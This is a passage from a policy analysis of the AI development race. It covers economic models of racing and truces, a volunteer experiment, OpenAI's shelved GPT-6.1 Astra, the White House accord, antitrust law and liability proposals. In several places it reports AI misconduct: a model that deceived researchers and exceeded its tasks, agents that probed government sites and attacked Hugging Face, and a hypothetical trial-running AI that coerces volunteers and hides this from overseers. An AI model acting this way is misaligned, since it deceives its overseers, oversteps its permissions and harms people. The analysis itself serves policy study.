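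Nobody has measured *κ*, and the results depend heavily on it. If a lead mattered half as much, developers would use 8% of their compute for capability research, the period would last 29 months, and the probability of catastrophe would be 49%. If a lead mattered twice as much, they would use 95%, and the probability would be 81%.

Many people will find 75% far too high, so Gan also refits the model to a probability of 25%. At that probability, a month of delay saves much less, and a weaker contest is enough to explain why developers refuse to delay.

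| | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Racing developer's hurdle, per month | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Common rule's hurdle, per month | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| Probability of catastrophe under the common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Part of the gap that closes if the contest goes first | 91% | 69% |
| Part that closes if the contest goes after the external cost | 39% | 20% |
| Mean of those two figures | 65% | 44% |

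When the probability is 25%, the external cost is on average the more important cause. Slowing down alone still achieves little. If one of the three adopted the common rule's pace and its rivals did not react, the probability would fall to between 18% and 19%, compared with 3.8% if all three followed the rule.

When the risk is below about 12%, impatience and the external cost are enough in the model to push developers past the assumed 50%, even without a contest. The 5% median from the 2023 survey of AI researchers is in this range, though Gan points out that the probability given a full-speed race should be higher than a general forecast. People who think the risk is low therefore can't conclude from this model that developers would stop racing, only that the race would have a different main cause.

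Gan's model is also limited because each developer chooses its pace only once. Real developers can watch each other and respond, which might sustain a truce that is impossible in the model.

### Safety research as a substitute

If developers won't slow down, they might still spend more on safety. Gan finds that this helps, but that developers offset part of the improvement by going faster. If safety research became 25% more productive and the pace stayed the same, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But with less hazard left to remove, another month of delay reduces the risk by less, so developers speed up, raising research from 50% to 61% of compute, and the probability falls only to 66%. Across the larger improvements Gan tried, the faster race cancelled 26% to 34% of the gain.

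Requiring every developer to devote 25% of its compute to safety, five times the baseline, has a similar effect. Developers raise capability research to 75% of compute, which leaves nothing for customers, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 54%. It would be 4% if developers devoted the same share of compute to safety under a common rule.

Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for safety controls and audits at the companies that signed it but sets no limit on speed. In the model, such an agreement can lower the risk by improving safety work, but each developer has as much reason to hurry as before.

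The size of the offset depends on the model's assumption that developers respond precisely to small changes in the danger. Real companies may be less calculating, in which case safety spending would do more good than Gan estimates.

### Publishing every advance

In the model, developers would slow down without a speed limit if they all published their capability advances fully and immediately. They would all work from the same technology, so nobody could get ahead and the contest would disappear. Each developer's research would also speed up progress and raise the danger for the whole industry, so each would face the same trade-off between progress and danger as the industry does. Each would therefore choose to slow to the pace the common rule would set.

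Real open-source releases fall far short of this. A developer that publishes after a delay keeps its lead until then, and one that holds some research back has a private reason to hurry. The model also leaves out the fact that published advances reach foreign rivals. Because Gan treats the danger as AI escaping its makers' control, the model does not include the risk that publication would help someone build a weapon. The result is more useful for understanding the race than as a policy, since it shows that developers hurry partly because they can keep their findings to themselves.

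### When delay adds risk

Delay isn't always safer, even in this model. It gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but it also keeps dangerous systems in use for longer. For developers racing at the baseline speed, the extra knowledge gained from another month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard by about 10.8%, while the longer exposure raises it by about 2.6%. Allowing for rounding, the net reduction is 8.3%.

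If safety researchers learned nothing from the extra time, each month of delay would only add risk by prolonging exposure, and even a common rule would not slow anyone down. The same would happen if systems in use posed a danger at a constant rate and training new ones posed none.

The balance also changes if AI takes over research more quickly. If the period lasts 9 months at full speed instead of 18, the same total danger falls in half the time, and a month of delay adds 6.4% through exposure while still saving about 11% through knowledge. A month of delay is then worth little more than half as much. In that case, no value of *κ* makes developers settle at 50% research, and at the baseline value they spend 95% on research.

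### A race between volunteers

Experiments can test whether people in a race behave as such models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited volunteers online, paired them as rival companies, and analysed the choices of 338 people in 172 pairs.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development and then saw each other's choice. Safe moved a player one step forward, and Unsafe moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last, so games lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. This risk rose in proportion to how often the player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%,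 depending on the group.

With a maximum of 90%, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 points each in a nine-round game, while two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 7 each, so both gain from mutual restraint. But each is tempted to break it, because a player who chose Unsafe just once against someone who always chose Safe would win outright and could expect about 99.

Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The 10% group differed from each of the other two by about a third of a standard deviation, which is a small to moderate effect. Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. They also expected people's general willingness to take risks to predict their choices, but it did not.

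The clearest other pattern was that players tended to copy their rivals. In the fullest analysis, the odds of a player switching from Safe to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. In a separate analysis that accounted for the possibility that some pairs were more reckless from the start, the figure was about 1.3, and chance could not quite be ruled out.

The evidence is weaker for the title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe choices. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step ahead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this result was barely significant and depended on whether the analysis accounted for first-round choices. When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often.

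The copying matters more for premise 3. One player's haste encouraged the other's, but players were also more likely to choose Safe after a rival had done so, so restraint by one side had some effect.

The experiment still differs greatly from the AI industry. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so nobody could endanger outsiders. Every player had a rival, so we can't tell from the results whether people would have been more careful without one. And volunteers playing for a few pounds may not behave like executives with billions at stake.

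### Two decisions at OpenAI

OpenAI is an example of a company holding back alone. On 28 September 2026 it confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The launch had been due in October. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests.

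OpenAI had also stopped training its latest models a few days earlier, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions on US government websites. This was its second halt in three months (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The first followed the attack on Hugging Face in July, and by August the company was shifting resources towards safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026).

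The day after OpenAI confirmed the shelving, it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. This is some evidence that restraint doesn't drive investors away, though OpenAI had not necessarily raised the money.

OpenAI also gave up less than it might seem by shelving the model, because it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, and could still sell those. A model that deceives people and ignores instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, so a company might withhold it for purely commercial reasons. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A company can also still use a withheld model for research, which sets the pace in Gan's model. The halts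 in training are closer to the kind of restraint Gan describes.

Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives to warn that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said the company took no extra precautions. *The New York Times* revealed this on 29 September, in an article that Business Standard also ran as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems, according to an AI-generated summary of the article in The Straits Times (2026).

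The executives' reply is what one would expect in a race, but companies without close rivals also have release dates. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that some staff had raised security concerns before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, when OpenAI faced much less competition. At least some of the carelessness probably had causes other than competition.

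The two decisions differ in what the executives knew and what they stood to lose by being cautious. When the employees sent their emails, the danger was hypothetical and better monitoring might have delayed the release. By September, OpenAI's agents had attacked another company in public view, and tests had revealed the faults of GPT-6.1 Astra. A company may well hold back alone once it has seen a specific problem, but still press on when the danger is uncertain. How it acts under uncertainty matters more for a catastrophe that gives no clear warning.

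Sam Altman seems to think outside pressure could make restraint harder. Basu reports that Altman put off selling OpenAI's shares to the public until the company could "make confident safety decisions".

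## Could developers slow down together without government?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin*, a paper by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), quotes both men and examines why such a pause is so hard to arrange.

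Developers might keep a truce without a court to enforce it, because each expects its rivals to hold back for as long as it does. Gan's model doesn't allow for this, but Fudenberg and Koh have built two models in which firms watch each other and respond. In both, self-interested firms sometimes stop racing without government involvement. If the AI industry works like that, premise 4 is doubtful.

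### A truce between two firms

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents the newer model, in which two firms can change their speed of development at any moment, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). A safety threshold marks the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with. It rises at a constant speed *g*, a fraction of full speed. There is no danger while neither firm is above the threshold. Once the more advanced firm crosses it, a catastrophe may occur at any time, and the risk may grow as that firm moves further above the threshold. A catastrophe ends both firms' profits for good.

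Each firm's profit is proportional to e^(*αA* − *βB*), where *A* is its own capability and *B* is its rival's. At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profit at the rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers it at the rate *β*. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both firms earn more when both advance.

Once the firms reach the threshold, they can either pace, advancing at speed *g* so that the danger never begins, or race ahead and face a hazard *λ*. If the hazard rises along the way, *λ* is the "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make racing worth the same to a firm. The outcome depends on two comparisons.

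1. If both firms race, each one's profit grows at the rate *α* − *β*. If both pace, it grows at only *g*(*α* − *β*). Pacing together costs each firm (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) in growth and removes the hazard, so both prefer it when *λ* is above (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).
2. If its rival races whatever happens, a firm that is slightly ahead loses more by pacing. Its own progress slows and its rival's doesn't, so it gives up growth of (1 − *g*)*α*. Pacing for a while is worth that only when *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*.

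These two cutoffs divide the possibilities into three regions. A pair of plans is an equilibrium if neither firm can gain by changing only its own plan.

| Effective hazard | Is it an equilibrium to race whatever happens? | Can firms level at the threshold pace forever? |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Yes | No |
| Between the cutoffs | Yes | Yes |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | No | Yes |

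One of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples falls in the middle region. Their unit of time is arbitrary. If it is 20 years, a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profit by 10% a year, and its rival's progress lowers it by 5%. Safety advances at half of full speed, and firms discount future profits at 15% a year. The hazard, assumed constant, is 4.5% a year, between the cutoffs of 2.5% and 5%. Two level firms can each expect profits worth 8 years of current earnings if they pace forever, compared with 6.9 years' worth if they race.

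Suppose one firm is at the threshold and the other is two years of full-speed progress behind. If the leader slows to half speed while the follower continues at full speed, the follower catches up after four years.

| What the firms do | Value to the leader, in years of current profit |
|---|---|
| Both race from the start | 6.9 |
| The leader paces until the rival catches up, then both pace | 7.4 |
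| The leader paces until the rival catches up, then both race | 6.8 |

Slowing down benefits the leading developer only if its rival slows down too, but the leader loses little if the rival doesn't. On these figures, the leader should slow down if it thinks the chance that the rival will follow is more than about one in six.

In the middle region, a firm does best to race if it expects its rival always to race, and to pace if it expects its rival to pace too. One way to keep both firms pacing is for each to stay at the threshold as long as the other does, and to race forever if the other departs from it.

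### When firms think the risk is low

When the hazard is below the lower cutoff, both firms do better by racing than by pacing, so neither wants a truce. This is true at a hazard of 2% a year, even though racing then carries an 18% chance of catastrophe within ten years. Each firm can guarantee itself the value of racing whatever its rival does, so no promise or threat from the rival can persuade it to pace forever. If the firms also discount the future heavily enough, racing is the only possible outcome when they start level at the threshold.

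The firms in this model count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted society's losses. The model also assumes that firms know the hazard, whereas real developers act on what they believe it to be. An industry that believed the hazard was 2% would race even if the true figure were 10%.

In this model, greater danger makes a truce easier, as long as the firms recognise the danger, because one firm's restraint can change what its rival does. In Tan's model, the severity of ruin did not affect a state's decision, because each state assumed that its rival would deploy anyway. Faster safety research also makes a truce easier, because firms give up less growth while they wait for it. Gan found that racing developers respond to better safety research by speeding up, so the value of that research may depend on whether a truce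 is already in place.

The truce is harder to start if capabilities are already ahead of safety. In the example, evenly matched firms will keep racing if they are more than about 15 months of full-speed progress above the threshold. At that distance, a pause would have to last about two and a half years for safety to catch up, and the danger would continue throughout. Someone who thinks, as Lifland does, that making AI safe would take many years of slowdown therefore has little reason to expect much from voluntary restraint.

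The most profitable truce for the firms is not always the safest. Under some assumptions about profits, two firms can earn more by taking turns running ahead of the safety threshold than by pacing.

This reasoning applies to two firms that know exactly where the threshold is. Nobody knows how much capability today's safety methods can handle, and developers who disagree about it may each think the other has broken the truce.

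### Hidden progress

Each firm must also notice when the other speeds up. AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, so a rival may see only progress that is months old. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag between developing a model and releasing it. A firm that breaks the truce can race unseen for the length of the lag, and by the time its rival responds, the rival can't catch up.

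Between the two cutoffs, pacing can survive only up to a certain lag. Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a limit of about 12 years in the example with a hazard of 4.5%, 21 months at a hazard of 3%, and about four months at 2.6%. The truce is thus most sensitive to secrecy when firms only just prefer it to a race. If every rate in the example were ten times as high, each of these limits would be a tenth as long.

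When the hazard is above the upper cutoff, pacing can remain an equilibrium however long the lag is. But once there is any lag, racing is also an equilibrium at every level of hazard, because a firm tied with a racing rival can't keep the industry below the threshold by slowing down on its own.

In this version of the model, an unreleased AI system earns no profit and poses no danger. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so the assumption of no danger is too optimistic. A developer that secretly broke a truce could harm outsiders before any rival could respond.

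*Racing to Ruin*, the earlier of the two papers, is about two firms that can't start again once they stop. The danger comes from building more advanced systems, not from using existing ones, so it ends when both firms stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where the danger outweighs the gain from pulling ahead of a rival that has stopped, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too.

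If the two firms compete, they may continue far beyond the point where they would do best together to stop. In one example, progress raises the value of the market at a rate of 0.3, and a firm level with its rival can raise its profit at a further rate of 0.5 by taking market share. The second gain comes entirely at the rival's expense, so the firms would do best together to stop when the hazard reaches 0.3, but competition may lead them to continue until it reaches 0.8.

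A delay in learning that a rival has stopped makes this worse. The firm that stops first falls behind while its rival, unaware, keeps adding to the danger. If the delay is long enough, racing until the catastrophe is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by stopping while the other races. With a shorter delay the firms eventually stop, but each would rather stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped.

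Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm suspects its rival may be the kind that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in catastrophe. When it is moderate, the firms may either stop at once or race until catastrophe, and when it is high, two rational firms very rarely race forever. At moderate trust, faster detection can make an early stop harder, because each firm loses less by waiting for the rival to stop first. The early stop becomes possible again only when detection is fast enough, so a modest improvement in monitoring could do harm even though a large one would help.

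### The White House accord

The AI industry's most prominent joint commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six company leaders signed on 29 September 2026. Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the six leaders as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia.

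The accord calls on companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control.

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. This covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and the company should make sure that its models don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
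3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the other layers and receives their reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The accord creates no legal requirements, though it says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu reports that Amodei described it as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

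All four layers are safety rules, so Gan expects the accord to leave the race unchanged. A company that ignored the accord would risk embarrassment but no legal penalty.

The accord also does little about hidden progress. Outside audits could support a truce if they showed rivals how far each company had got, but under the accord the auditors report to the company's own board. The regular meetings are more promising, because in the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms mainly need a reason to expect restraint from each other, which meetings might give them. But the companies agreed to meet to set safety standards, not to decide how fast to develop AI.

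### Evaluators inside the companies

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators from an organisation such as METR could track a company's internal research, which would shorten or remove the lag before rivals learn of its progress. A company might welcome this out of self-interest, because its rivals can safely hold back only if they can see that it is doing the same.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have given outside evaluators access without any law requiring it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced in October 2026 that six METR staff would have access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The evaluators publish independently within an agreed scope, but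 OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

A truce would require the evaluators to report quickly on how capable the unreleased models are. Companies are likely to consider this information confidential, which could delay its publication. Every serious competitor would also need to take part, because evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI can't tell either company what a third developer is doing.

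METR's position in two rival companies resembles part of a scheme that Alaga and Schuett proposed in *Coordinated pausing* in 2023. Whenever a frontier model failed tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer would stop working on that model and similar ones. Other developers would be told and would pause their own similar work. They would all resume only after someone had analysed the problem and put adequate safeguards in place.

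Alaga and Schuett compared four versions of this scheme:

| Version | Why developers would pause | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Nobody can reliably ensure that they do |
| Contract between developers | Financial penalties | A developer can pay the penalty and carry on |
| Mutual auditor | All have authorised one auditor to tell them when to pause and resume | Developers may not want to give an auditor so much power |
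| Law | A regulator can fine them | Legislation is slow, and companies may lobby to weaken it |

In "Coordinated Pausing", Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett thought that a mutual auditor, which would evaluate several developers' models, offered the best balance between what would be good for society and what developers might accept. They considered only ARC Evals, now called METR, able to do the job. The agreements of 2026 give METR access to the companies, but not the authority to tell them to pause.

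Alaga and Schuett also saw ways to abuse a pause. A leading developer might trigger one dishonestly to hold its rivals back, and a developer that had fallen behind might want one to catch up. If developers kept improving their methods during the pause, capabilities could increase suddenly when it ended. Even without abuse, a single developer outside the scheme might cause severe harm.

Five state legislators asked the industry for something similar on 3 September 2026, nine days before Amodei's essay. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), who were lead sponsors of the AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California, called on all frontier developers to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. They want developers to negotiate the framework jointly and third parties to be able to verify it.

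The legislators turned to the companies because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond, but they did not present this as a substitute for government action. In their statement, they did not set a speed, say what should happen to a company that breaks the framework, or mention that negotiating one might be illegal.

### The antitrust obstacle

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that slows down on its own has made no agreement, even if it hopes its rivals will follow. The truce in Fudenberg and Koh's model could therefore be legal if the firms arrived at it independently. But real developers would have to settle what counts as racing, how much capability is safe and who will check compliance, which would be hard without talking to one another.

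US courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting output, as illegal regardless of any benefits. They judge most others by their actual effects on competition, under the "rule of reason". Joint technical standards usually get this more lenient treatment, but an agreement to delay better products looks more like a limit on output. Developers therefore face less legal risk in agreeing on safety standards than in agreeing to slow down.

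Saving lives may not be a defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had decided in favour of competition and a trade group could not overrule that decision.

Alaga and Schuett, who stress that they are not antitrust experts, suggested some precautions. Developers could each commit to pausing without discussing it with the others. They could warn one another about dangerous capabilities without mentioning plans to pause, or leave the warnings to an independent auditor. They should not share commercially sensitive information, restrict prices or output for profit, or retaliate against companies that stay out. These precautions reduce the legal risk, but they also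 make a joint slowdown harder to negotiate.

On 18 September 2026, within a week of Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They allege that the companies made an illegal agreement to slow down, largely through the essay and the public replies to it on the day it was published (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They say this would make their subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to each company slowing down by itself.

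The complaint also cites the July statement *Pacing the Frontier* as a sign of earlier coordination. Public endorsements of an essay do not clearly amount to an agreement, and a lawsuit doesn't show that anyone broke the law. Even so, a company's lawyers may well advise its executives to say less about slowing down, which would make it harder for rivals to know what to expect.

Amodei foresaw the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety. Three days after the essay, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. Ferguson argued that such companies want barriers to keep new competitors out (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving a personal opinion and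 did not name Anthropic.

AI companies have also approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration dismissed the idea as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Outside the government, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and offer a different structure for safety talks.

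Antitrust experts have been less supportive of an exemption than of cooperation itself. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of them how the law should treat an agreement between AI companies to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes their answers anonymously. Most of those quoted opposed a formal exemption, and the most common view was that existing law could handle such agreements but that guidance from the authorities would help. One expert noted that industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another, citing the engineers' case, doubted that the authorities are allowed to weigh safety against a loss of competition.

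Several of the experts recommended a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan they have described. Such a letter could make cooperation much less risky, but it doesn't bind private plaintiffs, so subscribers could still sue.

### What a state would have to add

If developers already see the danger as serious, the government might need to do little more than legally permit them to negotiate a common pace and give inspectors the right to see unreleased models at every company. Congress would probably have to grant the permission, since guidance from the Justice Department or the FTC wouldn't stop private antitrust lawsuits. The inspectors would have to be free to report on capabilities without the companies' consent.

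Letting companies negotiate a slowdown could harm the public, because they would choose a pace that suited themselves and could use the same meetings to keep prices up or newcomers out. A state could avoid this by setting the limit itself, which would also bind domestic developers that refused to join a voluntary agreement. Companies that obey a legal limit have not made an agreement with one another, and US law generally allows competitors to lobby together for such a limit. One of the Chamber of Commerce's experts reached a similar conclusion, opposing an antitrust exemption and recommending regulation in advance as the best policy.

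If developers think the danger is small, they would rather race, so inspections and legal permission to slow down together will achieve little. The state would then have to impose a limit they don't want or make them pay for the risk to everyone else.

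## Could liability, insurance or a tax do the work instead?

A government that wants developers to take account of the risk to everyone else can make them pay for it and let each company choose its own speed. Courts can collect the money after an accident, and insurers or tax officials can collect it beforehand. If any of these methods got the price roughly right, premise 4 would be false and the government wouldn't need to limit developers' speed.

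### Where liability works well

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1984) compared lawsuits with safety rules set in advance as ways to prevent accidents. Which one a society should rely on depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the party causing the harm can pay for it, whether anyone is likely to sue, and what each system costs to run.

Lawsuits do well by these standards when the harm is moderate and easy to trace. In July 2026 a federal judge gave final approval to a $1.5 billion settlement between Anthropic and authors who alleged that it had pirated their work to train its AI, according to Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*. The authors knew which works were theirs and which company to sue, and no official had to foresee the problem and write a rule against it. A company worth $1.75 trillion,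 like the one in the earlier worked example, could pay that amount with less than a thousandth of its value. The authors' lawyers received about $101.5 million, or 7% of the settlement.

Liability works much less well for a catastrophe. Developers know their own models better than officials do, which favours liability, but they don't always know them well. OpenAI took more than a week to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at telling tests from real use, so a developer may also miss a dangerous ability before release. Courts are cheaper in one respect, because they act only when something goes wrong, whereas a regulator must pay inspectors every year. But a developer couldn't pay the damages for mass death, and the victims might be unable to sue.

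Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that using liability and regulation together is generally better than relying on either alone. Regulators set the wrong standards because they know too little, and companies take too little care if they might escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay.

Whether liability slows AI development depends on which kind applies. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so a developer that follows accepted safety practice owes nothing, however fast it goes. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, so a careful developer still has a financial reason to slow down if its work remains dangerous.

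### More harm than a company can pay for

Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages a court could award. Suppose an AI system helps someone release a pathogen that kills 80 million people. At $1 million a life, the damages would be $80 trillion. A developer worth $1.75 trillion could pay only about two cents of each dollar, so liability gives it no more reason to avoid this disaster than one with damages of $1.75 trillion.

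Suppose a safeguard would cut the chance of the disaster from 1% to 0.5% and would cost $20 billion. It would save the world an expected $400 billion but save the developer only $8.75 billion (0.5% of $1.75 trillion), so the developer would do without it. A safeguard that halved the number of deaths without changing the chance of a disaster would be worth nothing to the developer, which would go bankrupt either way. In an essay for Noema, the law professor Gabriel Weil uses the example of a system that kills a million people to make the same point, that a ruined company has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm gets.

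Even $1.75 trillion overstates what victims could collect. Most of a developer's market value reflects the profits investors expect, and much of that value would vanish after the disaster, before any victim was paid. Shareholders would lose their shares but would not have to pay the remaining damages.

After human extinction, nobody would be left to sue. The company would have lost everything too, so the threat of damages gives it no further reason to be careful.

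### Damages for near misses

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) accepts that ordinary damages can't deter disasters of this size. Weil wants courts to collect the money earlier through punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation. A jury would award them when an AI system did limited harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic.

Weil's example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It has trouble finding volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its human overseers. The drug injures 100 of them, causing each $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, which is divided among the 100 victims, so each receives $20 million in punitive damages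 as well as the $100,000.

In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a general formula for a victim's share:

*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ / *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ / *E*ₐ).

Here *N* is the expected harm too large for anyone to compensate, *C*ₚ is the victim's compensation, and *C*ₜ is the total compensable harm that the developer should have expected. The last fraction adjusts for how closely the victim's injury is connected to the catastrophic risk. *E*ₚ is 1 if precautions that halve this kind of injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and lower if they reduce it by less. *E*ₐ is the average of this value across all the injuries.

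Suppose the system in the trial also injures another 100 people through ordinary dosing errors, again at $100,000 each. Reducing harm from deception would reduce the catastrophic risk by the same proportion (*E*ₚ = 1), while reducing harm from dosing errors would do only a fifth as much (*E*ₚ = 0.2). The average is 0.6. Each victim of deception then receives about $16.7 million and each victim of a dosing error about $3.3 million, and the total is still $2 billion. The developer therefore gains little by fixing only the dosing errors.

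Under the proposal, a developer would pay for running a risk even if the catastrophe never came, and would pay while it was still solvent. That is attractive to anyone worried about a race, but the calculations hold only under fairly demanding conditions.

One condition is that near misses must be likely. If there were only a 10% chance that the system would reveal its faults by causing limited harm, a developer facing a $2 billion award would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. The award would have to be $20 billion to make up for the cases that never reach court. Weil's formula allows for this if *C*ₜ is the harm expected in advance, but he suggests estimating it from the harm the system has done, which would leave the award too low.

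The judgment-proof problem also returns when the risk is large. Weil applies the formula to a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. At $1 million for each of the 8.2 billion people alive, punitive damages would be $8.2 billion, which a large developer could pay. At a risk of about 1 in 4,700, they would reach $1.75 trillion and use up the company's entire value. Many AI researchers who worry about extinction put the overall risk far higher, though a single system might account for only a small part of it.

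Developers might respond by training their systems to avoid the small, embarrassing failures that serve as warnings, while doing little about the large ones. Weil concedes this problem in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* and would give heavy weight to the link between each injury and the catastrophic risk. That helps only if some near misses still happen, because a court can't award damages without a case.

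American law would have to change too. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which Weil thinks victims could seldom prove. Courts also dislike punitive awards that are many times the compensation, and in the clinical trial the award would be 200 times as large. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards much above nine times the compensation would satisfy due process. A legislature could drop the malice requirement, but it couldn't simply override the constitutional limit.

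Weil was answering Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who had argued that lawsuits should mainly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. They worried that strict liability would hold back innovation, that the law would develop too slowly, and that some developers would ignore the threat of damages. Weil replies that legislators can settle the rules before any accident happens, and that subsidies are a better way to reward useful innovation than letting companies impose risks for free. Regulators also have difficulty estimating the risk, and a jury at least knows how the system failed.

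That last reply is persuasive about the comparison with regulators, but it doesn't make the jury's figure any more reliable. Two juries could easily differ by a factor of a hundred, and a developer that expected this would have only a vague idea of how much it might have to pay.

Even Weil's scheme would not cover some of the danger from a race. *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) gives the example of a company that publishes details of its model, which helps slower rivals catch up. The leader then hurries and takes less care, and someone is harmed. No court would hold the company that published the details responsible. Developers might also move to countries with weaker rules, and governments are often immune from lawsuits over their own use of AI. Liability also would not end the contest for the prize. In Gan's model, that contest keeps the probability of catastrophe at 33% even when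 each developer counts all the harm its research does to the others.

### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with more coverage for systems with more dangerous abilities. A developer could deploy a system only if it persuaded an insurer that the system was safe enough, or showed that it had enough money from investors to cover claims itself. Developers would pay for the risk in advance, and a reckless executive would have to convince a more cautious insurer.

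However, an insurance requirement that began at deployment would start too late. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so the insurance would also have to cover training and internal use.

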